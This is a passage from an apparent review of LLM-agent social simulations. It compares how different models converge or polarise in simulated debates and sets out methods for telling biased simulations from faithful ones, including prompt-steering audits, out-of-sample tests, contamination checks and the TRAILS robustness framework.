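The EASE comparison used one old model and one very small one. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) tested newer models under identical rules. Ten agents discussed electric car subsidies for 20 rounds, reading everyone's statements. After each round, they answered six survey questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from -1 to 1.

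In one experiment, the personas committed the agents to opposite sides. Without any discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side for all 20 rounds, whichever of five models it used. With discussion, the final standard deviation of opinions varied widely:

| Model | Standard deviation after discussion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 |
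| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 |

The two GPT-4.1 camps stayed apart, while 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents changed sides. The personas and rules were the same, so the difference must come from the model. The models differ in training data, size and later training, so this comparison can't identify which of these is responsible.

A second experiment started with a mix of milder opinions, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Claude Opus 5 agents became nearly unanimous whether or not they talked to each other. Their standard deviation fell to 0.16 after discussion and to 0.14 when they only answered the survey repeatedly, so discussion had almost no effect on their spread. Discussion did bring the GPT-4.1 agents closer together, though not to near unanimity. Their standard deviation rose to 0.60 without discussion and fell to 0.34 with it.

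Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also gave agents group labels based on their initial opinions, told them each group's position, and had them give more weight to their own group. The standard deviation of GPT-4.1 agents' opinions then rose from 0.47 to 0.58, which the researchers describe as outright polarisation. Yet the same model reached 0.60 without discussion, so the labels may only have cancelled the moderating effect of discussion. With the other models, the spread of opinions held steady or shrank. No population split when its agents started neutral.

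The ranking of models was similar when the topic was a four-day working week. Both topics are economic, and each version had at most five runs, so the same models might behave differently in an argument about abortion.

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) found an even larger gap between models. In free-text discussions among six agents, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.8 agents ended with a spread of 3.0 and GPT-5.5 agents with a spread of 4.6. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents, the final spread was between 59 and 76. In both studies, Gemini agents held their positions, while Claude Opus and recent GPT agents gave way. However, a model's developer doesn't reliably predict whether its agents will give way, since Claude Sonnet 5 agents kept much more of their disagreement than Claude Opus 5 agents did.

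### Instructions that contain the result

Yang also tested the effect of a single instruction on two communities, one starting with low opinions and the other with high. With ordinary prompts, the gap shrank to 38–55% of its original size, depending on the model. With an instruction to show confirmation bias (favouring information that fits existing beliefs), the gap ended at 102–109% of its original size. All five models followed this pattern, so the instruction mattered more than the choice of model in this test.

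Researchers who add such instructions usually want agents to behave more like people, who do show confirmation bias. But the simulation then can't show whether division would arise without that bias. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examined 576 simulations from 350 papers to see how common this problem is. PIMMUR stands for six requirements: varied profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Minimal control means that prompts shouldn't steer agents towards the result, and unawareness means that agents shouldn't be able to tell which experiment they are in.

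The researchers showed the published prompts to six recent models. The models correctly identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases and judged that the prompts steered agents in 50.6%. For studies of polarisation and echo chambers, these two rates were 63% and 53%. In a pilot with 39 papers, older models correctly identified the experiment in 50.8% of cases. This suggests that the problem grows as models improve, although the two sets of papers also differed.

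The figure for steering is less reliable than the one for recognition. GPT-5.6 flagged 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 only 27%, and the models often counted ordinary personality traits as steering. In a check on 33 simulations, they agreed only moderately with human judges. The recognition figure also has a limit, because a model that can name an experiment when asked won't necessarily recognise it while playing a user. Only rerunning the studies can show whether recognition affects the results.

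The PIMMUR team reran five simulations, including one of fake news by Liu and colleagues (2024), whose original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. When the team deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. A gap remained when the team reworded both versions, so the drop wasn't just a reaction to different phrasing. A third of the agents still believed the news without the instruction, so it had enlarged the effect but not created all of it.

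Another rerun concerned balance theory, which predicts, for example, that people befriend their enemies' enemies. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) had told agents who was friends with whom, and all the models recognised the theory. When agents instead had to infer relationships from conversation, the share of balanced groups of three fell from 61% to 34%. When the team tested the changes separately, disguising the experiment accounted for most of the fall. But agents who have to infer their relationships also have less information, so recognition may not explain the whole difference.

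The other three gave mixed results. Messages passed along a chain of agents lost their meaning faster when the prompt no longer demanded accuracy. Agents followed the majority less often when they learned its opinion through discussion than when the prompt stated it. But in a simulation of network growth by De Marzo and colleagues (2023), a few agents attracted a very large number of friends even when agents couldn't see how popular anyone was. This suggests that agents can produce unequal follower counts, like those on Larooij and Törnberg's platform, without being told who is popular.

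The team chose studies that had broken the rules on steering or awareness, so the reruns don't show how often published findings would fail. None of the five studies measured polarisation or echo chambers, so Yang's comparison and the persona deletions are more direct evidence that the researcher's text can cause either.

### What the model learned, what later training added, and what the researcher wrote

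Papers often attribute exaggerated division to "bias in the model". This can mean what the model learned from its initial training text or what developers added later, and researchers sometimes use the phrase for effects of their own prompts. The evidence differs for each of these three sources.

Polarised text can make a model more hostile. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) gave models further training on tweets by US partisans. Afterwards, the models' sentences about the other side were almost seven times as likely to be negative as those about their own. Removing half of either the hostile or the self-praising sentences from the training data weakened the bias only slightly. This is causal evidence, but the added text was all from partisans, so it doesn't show that the much more varied text in a model's original training has the same effect.

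The evidence on original training is correlational. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found that the training data for several open models leaned left at every stage, and that the models' political positions correlated strongly with those in the data. Most models already showed this pattern before assistant training and kept it afterwards, so assistant training probably isn't the main source of their political leaning. This leaning doesn't necessarily exaggerate division, because it could just as well pull both camps to the same side, as happened in Taubenfeld and colleagues' debates.

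Further training can correct agents' tendency to converge too much, whatever caused it. In the DEBATE comparison by Chuang and colleagues, the standard deviation of privately held opinions fell over a discussion by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. After the model was trained further on human conversations, the fall among agents was only 0.06, so they converged slightly less than people.

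Nudo and colleagues attribute their agents' exaggeration to training and optimisation instead of prompt design. Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because it changed what the prompt contained without changing each model's training. If anything, the large effect of adding past tweets is evidence that the prompt matters.

The causal evidence is strongest for the text the researcher writes, because anyone can delete a sentence and run the simulation again. Some sentences, such as an instruction to show confirmation bias, describe the behaviour directly. Others, such as "You are a strong Democrat", don't mention following or reposting, so the model has to supply the link between party and behaviour from its training. Michailidis and colleagues deleted that sentence and showed that the party label triggers the segregation, but the stereotype it triggers must come from the model.

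Separating the effect of the model's training from that of the persona would require an experiment that keeps the persona fixed and changes only the training. Taubenfeld and colleagues did this for opinions. They retrained Mistral to answer as a Republican, and the opinions of their debating agents shifted with the model. Neither they nor the researchers who trained models on partisan tweets let the retrained agents choose whom to follow. It is therefore plausible but untested that polarised training text causes agents to build overly segregated networks.

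## How can a biased simulation be told from a faithful one?

Agents can divide a network more than people do for at least three reasons, and each needs a different fix. A single comparison between agents and people isn't enough to tell which reasons apply. The ten checks below, from choosing a measure to simulating a field experiment, can help narrow them down.

### Three faults that look alike

Overfitting happens when researchers adjust a simulation's settings until it matches one dataset, but the simulation then fails on another. A systematic bias is an error in the same direction across datasets. A simulation can also get the right total for the wrong reasons, either because errors in different parts of the network cancel out or because a process unlike the human one happens to give the same number.

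These invented signed errors in modularity show what each fault might look like:

| Fault | Dataset used to adjust settings | Three new datasets | Errors for subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 0.00 | +0.06, −0.05, −0.04 | Any pattern |
| Systematic bias | +0.05 | +0.06, +0.04, +0.05 | Mostly in one direction |
| Right total, wrong reasons | 0.00 | +0.01, 0.00, −0.01 | Often large, but they cancel |

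Gu and colleagues suggested that Llama and Gemini were "overfitting to echo chamber dynamics", but they were describing a systematic bias, because both models overshot the network under study. An overfitted simulation matches the data it was adjusted to. Fitting to more varied data or using fewer adjustable settings can cure overfitting, but neither would help with this bias, which calls for a different model or persona.

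In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) list five obstacles to simulating people, three of which roughly match these faults. One is failure to generalise to new contexts, and another is bias, which they define as systematic inaccuracy about particular social groups. The third is "alienness", where a model produces human-looking results by a process unlike a human one. For example, researchers who examined how a small language model did a form of clock arithmetic found that it used trigonometric identities, which could not be seen from its correct answers.

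### Choosing the measure and benchmark in advance

Suppose a team simulates an argument about a proposed congestion charge. Its 1,000 agents represent 1,000 real users, whose reposts in March form the human network. Before running the simulation, the team writes down its measure (modularity, with shuffled copies as a baseline), its benchmark (the March network) and its tolerance (a gap of up to 0.02).

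Without this step, the team could choose its conclusion by choosing which comparisons to report. The agents on Chirper.ai were more divided than people on two measures of ideology and less divided on two others. A team with five measures and three plausible benchmarks can make 15 comparisons, and some will probably show that the agents exaggerate division while others show that they understate it.

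Writing the choice down prevents that kind of selection but doesn't make the choice a good one. Larooij and Törnberg use the standard of operational validity, which requires a simulation's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. Many social media simulations fall short because researchers check whether the agents' posts match the style of real posts, although the purpose is to test a feed algorithm. Unless the algorithm responds to style, who reacts to whom, and when, matters more.

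Few studies have met this standard. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, the preprint of their review, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) found that 22 of 35 studies used subjective validation as their only main method. In some, the researchers or paid online workers judged whether the behaviour was believable, and in others a language model did.

### How large a gap could chance produce?

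Across the team's ten simulation runs, modularity averages 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the real users. The standard deviation between runs is 0.02, so the average is uncertain by about 0.006 (0.02 divided by the square root of 10).

The human network's modularity is uncertain too, because another March might have gone differently. To estimate this uncertainty, the team randomly splits the days of the month into two halves, builds a network from each, and compares their modularity, repeating this many times. If the difference between halves has a standard deviation of 0.03, the figure for the whole month is uncertain by roughly half that, or 0.015. Each half has fewer ties than the full month, so its modularity should be compared only with the other half's.

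Together, the two sources of uncertainty give a 95% margin of about ±0.03, so the gap of 0.08 is unlikely to be due to chance. Running the simulation 100 times would hardly narrow the margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human data.

Repeating the simulation can't reveal a flaw that every run shares, such as a misleading prompt. The split data also miss some of the real variation, because all the days in March belong to the same phase of the debate.

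The same idea applies to individuals. Anthis and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues, who built agents from interviews with 1,052 Americans and compared each agent's survey answers with the person's own. Because people don't always repeat their answers, Park and colleagues surveyed them again two weeks later. The agents predicted people's answers 85% as well as people's own earlier answers did. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would have matched 68%, which is 32 points short of a perfect score but only 12 points short of people's own consistency.

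### Matching ties and keeping the sign

The team's agents repost a tenth less than the real users, which raises the modularity expected by chance. When the team reruns the simulation with the same number of reposts as in the human data, modularity falls from 0.60 to 0.58, so the missing reposts accounted for a quarter of the original gap between the simulation and the human data.

Next, it shuffles both networks. The shuffled copies have an average modularity of 0.30 in both cases, so the real network is 0.22 above chance and the simulated one 0.28. The simulated network's modularity is still 0.06 too high, which is 12% of the real network's raw modularity but 27% of its modularity above chance.

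These steps rule out missing ties as the cause of the remaining gap. They don't show that the extra division is about the congestion charge, because people from the same district may simply repost each other. A measure based on opinions, such as assortativity, would help settle that.

The team reports the gap with its sign, as +0.06. Larooij and Törnberg describe a Reddit simulation that shows why the sign matters. Its agents copied earlier likes and dislikes more strongly than people do. A report that the simulation "reproduced the herd effect" would be true but would hide this exaggeration, which could affect any test of a ranking algorithm.

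### Freezing the settings and testing elsewhere

The team then adjusts the share of each feed that comes from strangers until the gap in March disappears. The resulting match is not evidence of accuracy, because the team tuned the simulation to produce it. The same caution applies to the rewiring probabilities that Gu and colleagues fitted to their networks.

To find out whether the adjustment works more generally, the team freezes every setting and simulates three new cases:

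| Dataset | Signed error |
|---|---|
| March, used for fitting | 0.00 |
| Same city, June | +0.05 |
| Congestion charge in another city | +0.06 |
| Dispute over an airport runway | +0.04 |

All three new errors are positive and larger than the margin of 0.03, so the adjustment hid a bias in March without removing it. If the errors had been +0.05, −0.06 and −0.04, overfitting to March would have been a better explanation.

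The direction of the errors alone would be weak evidence. If a simulation is equally likely to overshoot or undershoot, its errors on three independent datasets will all be in the same direction 25% of the time, compared with 3% for six datasets. The June test is less demanding than the runway test because many of the same people and popular accounts appear in both March and June.

Success on new data would make overfitting unlikely but wouldn't rule out errors that cancel each other. If the team changes its prompt in response to the June result, the June data become fitting data too, and the team would have to test the revised simulation on data it hasn't used.

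### Checking individuals and subgroups

Breaking the totals down by camp could reveal where the bias comes from. In this example, the real supporters and opponents of the charge are equally loyal to their own side, but the agents are not:

| Reposts that stay within the camp | Real users | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 80% | 90% |
| Opponents | 80% | 70% |
| Everyone in March, when each camp made half the reposts | 80% | 80% |
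| Everyone in June, when supporters made three-quarters | 80% | 85% |

The two errors cancelled in March, but supporters were more active in June, so the errors didn't cancel then. If opponents had made three-quarters of the reposts, the agents' total would have been 75% and the same simulation would have understated division. A bias that looks systematic can therefore depend on which debates the researchers happened to choose.

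Comparing individuals is harder, although Tonin and colleagues did so for friendships, using survey respondents. Larooij and Törnberg argue that an agent should act as the person it represents would in the simulated situation, not just stay consistent with its persona. Testing this would usually require experiments with the same people, or records of their online behaviour, which raises privacy problems.

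Researchers should also compare how much individuals vary. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 points. Each player receives the points they request, plus 20 more if they request exactly one point less than the other player. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, while language models almost always chose 19 or 20. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this lack of variety the "average persona" problem. A simulated social network with this problem could leave out unusually isolated users.

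Agents that match every subgroup could still be using the wrong process. Makers of older simulations tried to limit this risk with pattern-oriented modelling, which requires one model to reproduce several different patterns. The congestion-charge agents might have to match how divided the camps are, how unequally followers are distributed and how fast news crosses between the camps. A wrong process is less likely to reproduce all three. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that language-model agents make decisions through weights that researchers can't inspect. Simulations that use them therefore depend more on such indirect tests than equation-based models, whose rules anyone can read.

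### Swapping the model and the party labels

The team can next repeat the June simulation with other language models. If one model gives an error of +0.05 and another gives −0.04, the result depends on which model is used and can't be a finding about social media.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because they are trained on many of the same texts. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, names Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, as one of the main sources of training data. Common Crawl supplies 85% of Dolma, a training dataset published in full. Models from different companies could easily learn the same stereotype of a partisan from these pages.

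Researchers can test for such a stereotype by rewording or removing party labels. They might replace "Democrat" with "left", list positions on issues without naming a party, or leave out politics altogether. If division falls sharply, the label was triggering much of it, as in Michailidis and colleagues' experiment. But a drop doesn't show which version is right, so the researchers would have to compare each one with people again.

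A simulation could also give the parties invented names. Agents would still be assigned to a side but couldn't draw on training text about Democrats and Republicans. If they still sorted by party, the cause might be a general tendency to choose others with the same label, like the preference for a shared favourite colour that Papachristou and Yuan found.

### Using events the model can't have read about

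A simulation can also look faithful because the model's training data included the result it is supposed to produce. According to Larooij and Törnberg, the data may contain the historical events or online conversations that the agents are meant to recreate, or scientific papers about the pattern that the researchers hope will emerge. Reproducing the real conversation would make a simulation look more accurate than it is, while drawing on papers about echo chambers could make it too divided.

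One defence is to simulate something that happened after the model's training data ends. According to Barolo, GPT-5 had a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024. A dispute that began in 2025 would therefore not have been in its training data.

Comparing two models with different cutoffs makes the test stronger. Suppose a newer model could have read about a 2025 dispute and an older one couldn't:

| Absolute error | Newer model | Older model |
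|---|---|---|
| 2025 dispute, after only the older model's cutoff | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2026 dispute, after both cutoffs | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The newer model's advantage disappears when neither model could have read about the dispute, which suggests that the advantage came from memory. If the newer model were better at imitating people, it should have done better on both disputes. But there was only one dispute of each kind, and the one neither model could have read about might have been harder to simulate.

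Testing a model on events from after its training cutoff only partly guards against contamination, because its training data still includes journalists' descriptions of partisans in earlier disputes. Researchers also need to switch off web search, which would let an agent look up recent events. They could check for contamination directly if they had the training data, but companies rarely publish it, even when they release a model's weights. The OLMo 2 models are among the few exceptions.

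### Repeating a field experiment on agents

Researchers who want to test a remedy need to know how agents respond to change. A simulation might match an undisturbed network perfectly, yet its agents might react too strongly, or not at all, when someone alters the feed. The most direct check is to repeat, with agents, an experiment already run on people.

Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment is a good candidate for testing a simulation. It reduced users' exposure to like-minded content without measurably changing their attitudes. If agents' attitudes shifted by 0.12 standard deviations or more under the same treatment, the agents would be too easily influenced.

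But agents would also pass this test if their opinions were frozen or if they ignored their feeds. The team should therefore also check engagement, which did change. Facebook users in the treatment group engaged less with like-minded content overall but were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw. Agents that reproduced both changes while keeping their attitudes would be much more convincing.

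No published study appears to have tried this with Nyhan and colleagues' experiment. The best evidence that language models can predict experimental results comes from experiments on individuals. Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 experiments with representative US samples. According to Anthis and colleagues, it predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error.

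That result is impressive, but it doesn't show whether simulations exaggerate. If a model predicted exactly twice the true effect in every experiment, its predictions would still explain all the variation. Predicting each experiment's average effect also doesn't show what happens when thousands of agents react to one another. The published results of old experiments may also be in the training data. A team could avoid this problem by publishing its simulated result before a field experiment ends.

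### Which changes should matter?

Swapping models and rewording prompts can change a simulation's results, but not every difference counts against the simulation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, by Jinyi Ye, Lei Cao, Ding Chen and Emilio Ferrara, proposes distinguishing changes to the setup that represent real social conditions from those that have no counterpart in society. The results can legitimately depend on real conditions, such as how strongly a network is already sorted by opinion, but the conclusion shouldn't depend on whether a persona is written as a paragraph or as bullet points.

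Ye and colleagues' main example is a network of 100 GPT-5.2 agents discussing whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. Each agent has a fixed stance from -2 to 2. In each of 15 rounds, an agent has a 30% chance of being active, and active agents see up to five recent posts from their neighbours. They ran every version 30 times.

They first varied how sorted the starting network was, swapping partners so that every agent kept the same number of ties:

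| Assortativity of starting network | Final assortativity of interactions | Interactions within a stance group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02–0.10 | 0.142 | 46.2% |
| 0.12–0.20 | 0.247 | 54.2% |
| 0.22–0.30 | 0.287 | 53.8% |

Slightly more sorted networks led to clearly more sorted interactions. The first two columns use different formulas, so the difference between them doesn't show how much division the agents added.

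Increasing the feed from five posts to ten raised final assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277. Neither extending the agents' memory from two rounds to four nor making them active more often made a significant difference.

Later in 2026, the same researchers repeated and extended these tests in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, with partly different results. The table shows the change in assortativity, with asterisks marking changes that were not statistically significant:

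| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas in prose, not bullet points | −0.194 | −0.002* | −0.035 | −0.023* |
| Agents active 50% of the time, not 30% | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| Memory of four rounds, not two | −0.009* | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| Feed of ten posts, not five | +0.001* | +0.010* | +0.015 | +0.008* |

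For GPT-5.2, feed size no longer had an effect, but activity now did. The first study didn't correct its p-values for the number of tests, so some changes may have looked significant by chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could just about explain the different results for feed size. One audit may therefore not be enough, even with 30 runs per version.

Switching to prose personas had the largest effect, although it should have mattered least. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but picked the same account to interact with in only 55.1% of decisions. They interacted more often with other stance groups, and assortativity fell by 0.194, more than the 0.145 difference between the least and most sorted starting networks in the first study.

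Prose personas raised the share of interactions that stayed within a stance group by 7.2 percentage points for DeepSeek agents, but lowered it by 5.1 points for GPT-5.2 agents. Averaging the two models' results would hide most of this sensitivity.

Testing agents one at a time wouldn't reliably reveal the problem, because interaction can magnify or hide an agent's sensitivity to how its persona is formatted. In the same study, agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Rewriting a persona from prose into bullet points changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against four simple programmed opponents. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the rate fell by 75 points, from 98.2% to 23.0%. Putting the persona in a table changed the rate by 59 points against the programmed opponents but by only 1 point between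 agents.

### Four possible verdicts

Ye and colleagues organise these tests with a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It lists eight aspects of a simulation's design, such as the model, memory and network, and five aspects of how the prompt presents it, such as format and wording. Researchers state their claim, choose what to vary, and decide in advance how much the result may change. They then give one of four verdicts:

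- *Robust*: the claim holds in every version tested, and the tests were broad and precise enough.
- *Scope-limited*: the claim holds only under some of the social conditions tested.
- *Implementation-sensitive*: a change that shouldn't matter substantially alters the conclusion.
- *Inconclusive*: the tests were too narrow or too imprecise to decide.

The first study classed the claim that GPT-5.2 agents form echo chambers as scope-limited, because interactions within stance groups passed 50% only when the starting network was moderately or highly sorted. But 50% is a questionable threshold when agents belong to three groups (for, against and neutral). In the least sorted network, 46.2% of interactions were within a group and assortativity was 0.142. If both measures used these three groups, those figures imply that chance would put only about 37% of interactions within a group, so even this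 network was more divided than a random one.

The follow-up changed the verdict to inconclusive because nobody had specified what level of division would count as an echo chamber. Thirty runs per version gave precise estimates of the change in assortativity, but without a criterion set in advance, they couldn't show whether the claim was true.

Researchers can also disagree about which changes are relevant. Ye and colleagues treat the agents' activity rate as irrelevant to echo chambers, although real users differ in how often they log in. The effect of activity rate is evidence of an artefact if the rate is irrelevant, but it limits the scope of the claim if the rate counts as a social condition.

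A robust conclusion wouldn't show that a simulation is faithful. If every model has learned the same exaggerated picture of partisans, the exaggeration could persist through every change of format, memory and feed. Ye and colleagues accept this and say that claims about people need separate evidence from human participants.

### Is all this checking worthwhile?

Critics can fairly reply that every method is sensitive to arbitrary choices. Surveys depend on question wording, and older simulations depend on their starting conditions. Ye and colleagues agree, but note that other fields have routines for handling this. Statisticians, for example, can run a multiverse analysis, which repeats a calculation under every reasonable set of choices. Simulations with language models need an equivalent because the prompt is a new source of variation, and nobody can tell by reading two prompts whether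 they will produce similar results.

A more serious objection is the number of agent decisions a full audit would require. Two settings for each of the 13 aspects in TRAILS give 8,192 combinations. At 30 runs each and about 450 agent decisions per run, as in Ye and colleagues' network, testing them all would take about 110 million decisions. Changing one aspect at a time would be far more practical, at 14 versions and about 189,000 decisions, but it would miss combined effects, such as the opposite effects that prose personas had on DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 agents in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*.

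Ye and colleagues suggest that how thoroughly a simulation is audited should depend on what the study claims. A study that only explores a possibility needs to show that its result doesn't depend on one prompt, model or random seed. One that claims to explain why networks divide should also vary the parts of the simulation that its explanation relies on. A study used to advise platforms or governments needs the most thorough audit. All researchers should list what they left untested so that others can test it.

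Some critics would go further and use simulations only to suggest hypotheses. Anthis and colleagues are optimistic about the method, but their recommendation for now is similar. They consider simulations ready for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They expect wider uses as researchers work on the remaining problems, for instance by building personas from long interviews or by asking a model to predict a person's behaviour as an expert would, instead of role-playing the person.

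Larooij and Törnberg are more doubtful. In their view, an older simulation could be trusted if it matched reality closely, or if it was so simple that anyone could see why it worked, like Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods segregate. Language-model agents are hard to match to real people and too complicated for anyone to see why they behave as they do. The evidence from Park and colleagues suggests that a close match is still possible, at least for survey answers, but nobody has yet shown the same accuracy for a whole network.

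Ye and colleagues respond to the view that simulations should only be used to generate hypotheses by noting that researchers already use them to evaluate platform policies and public-health measures. Claims that pass an audit across several models deserve more weight than claims that don't, even if both deserve less than evidence from people.

Bias matters even when simulations are used only to generate hypotheses. An exaggerated baseline can change which remedy looks best, so a platform that can run only one field trial might never test the better one.
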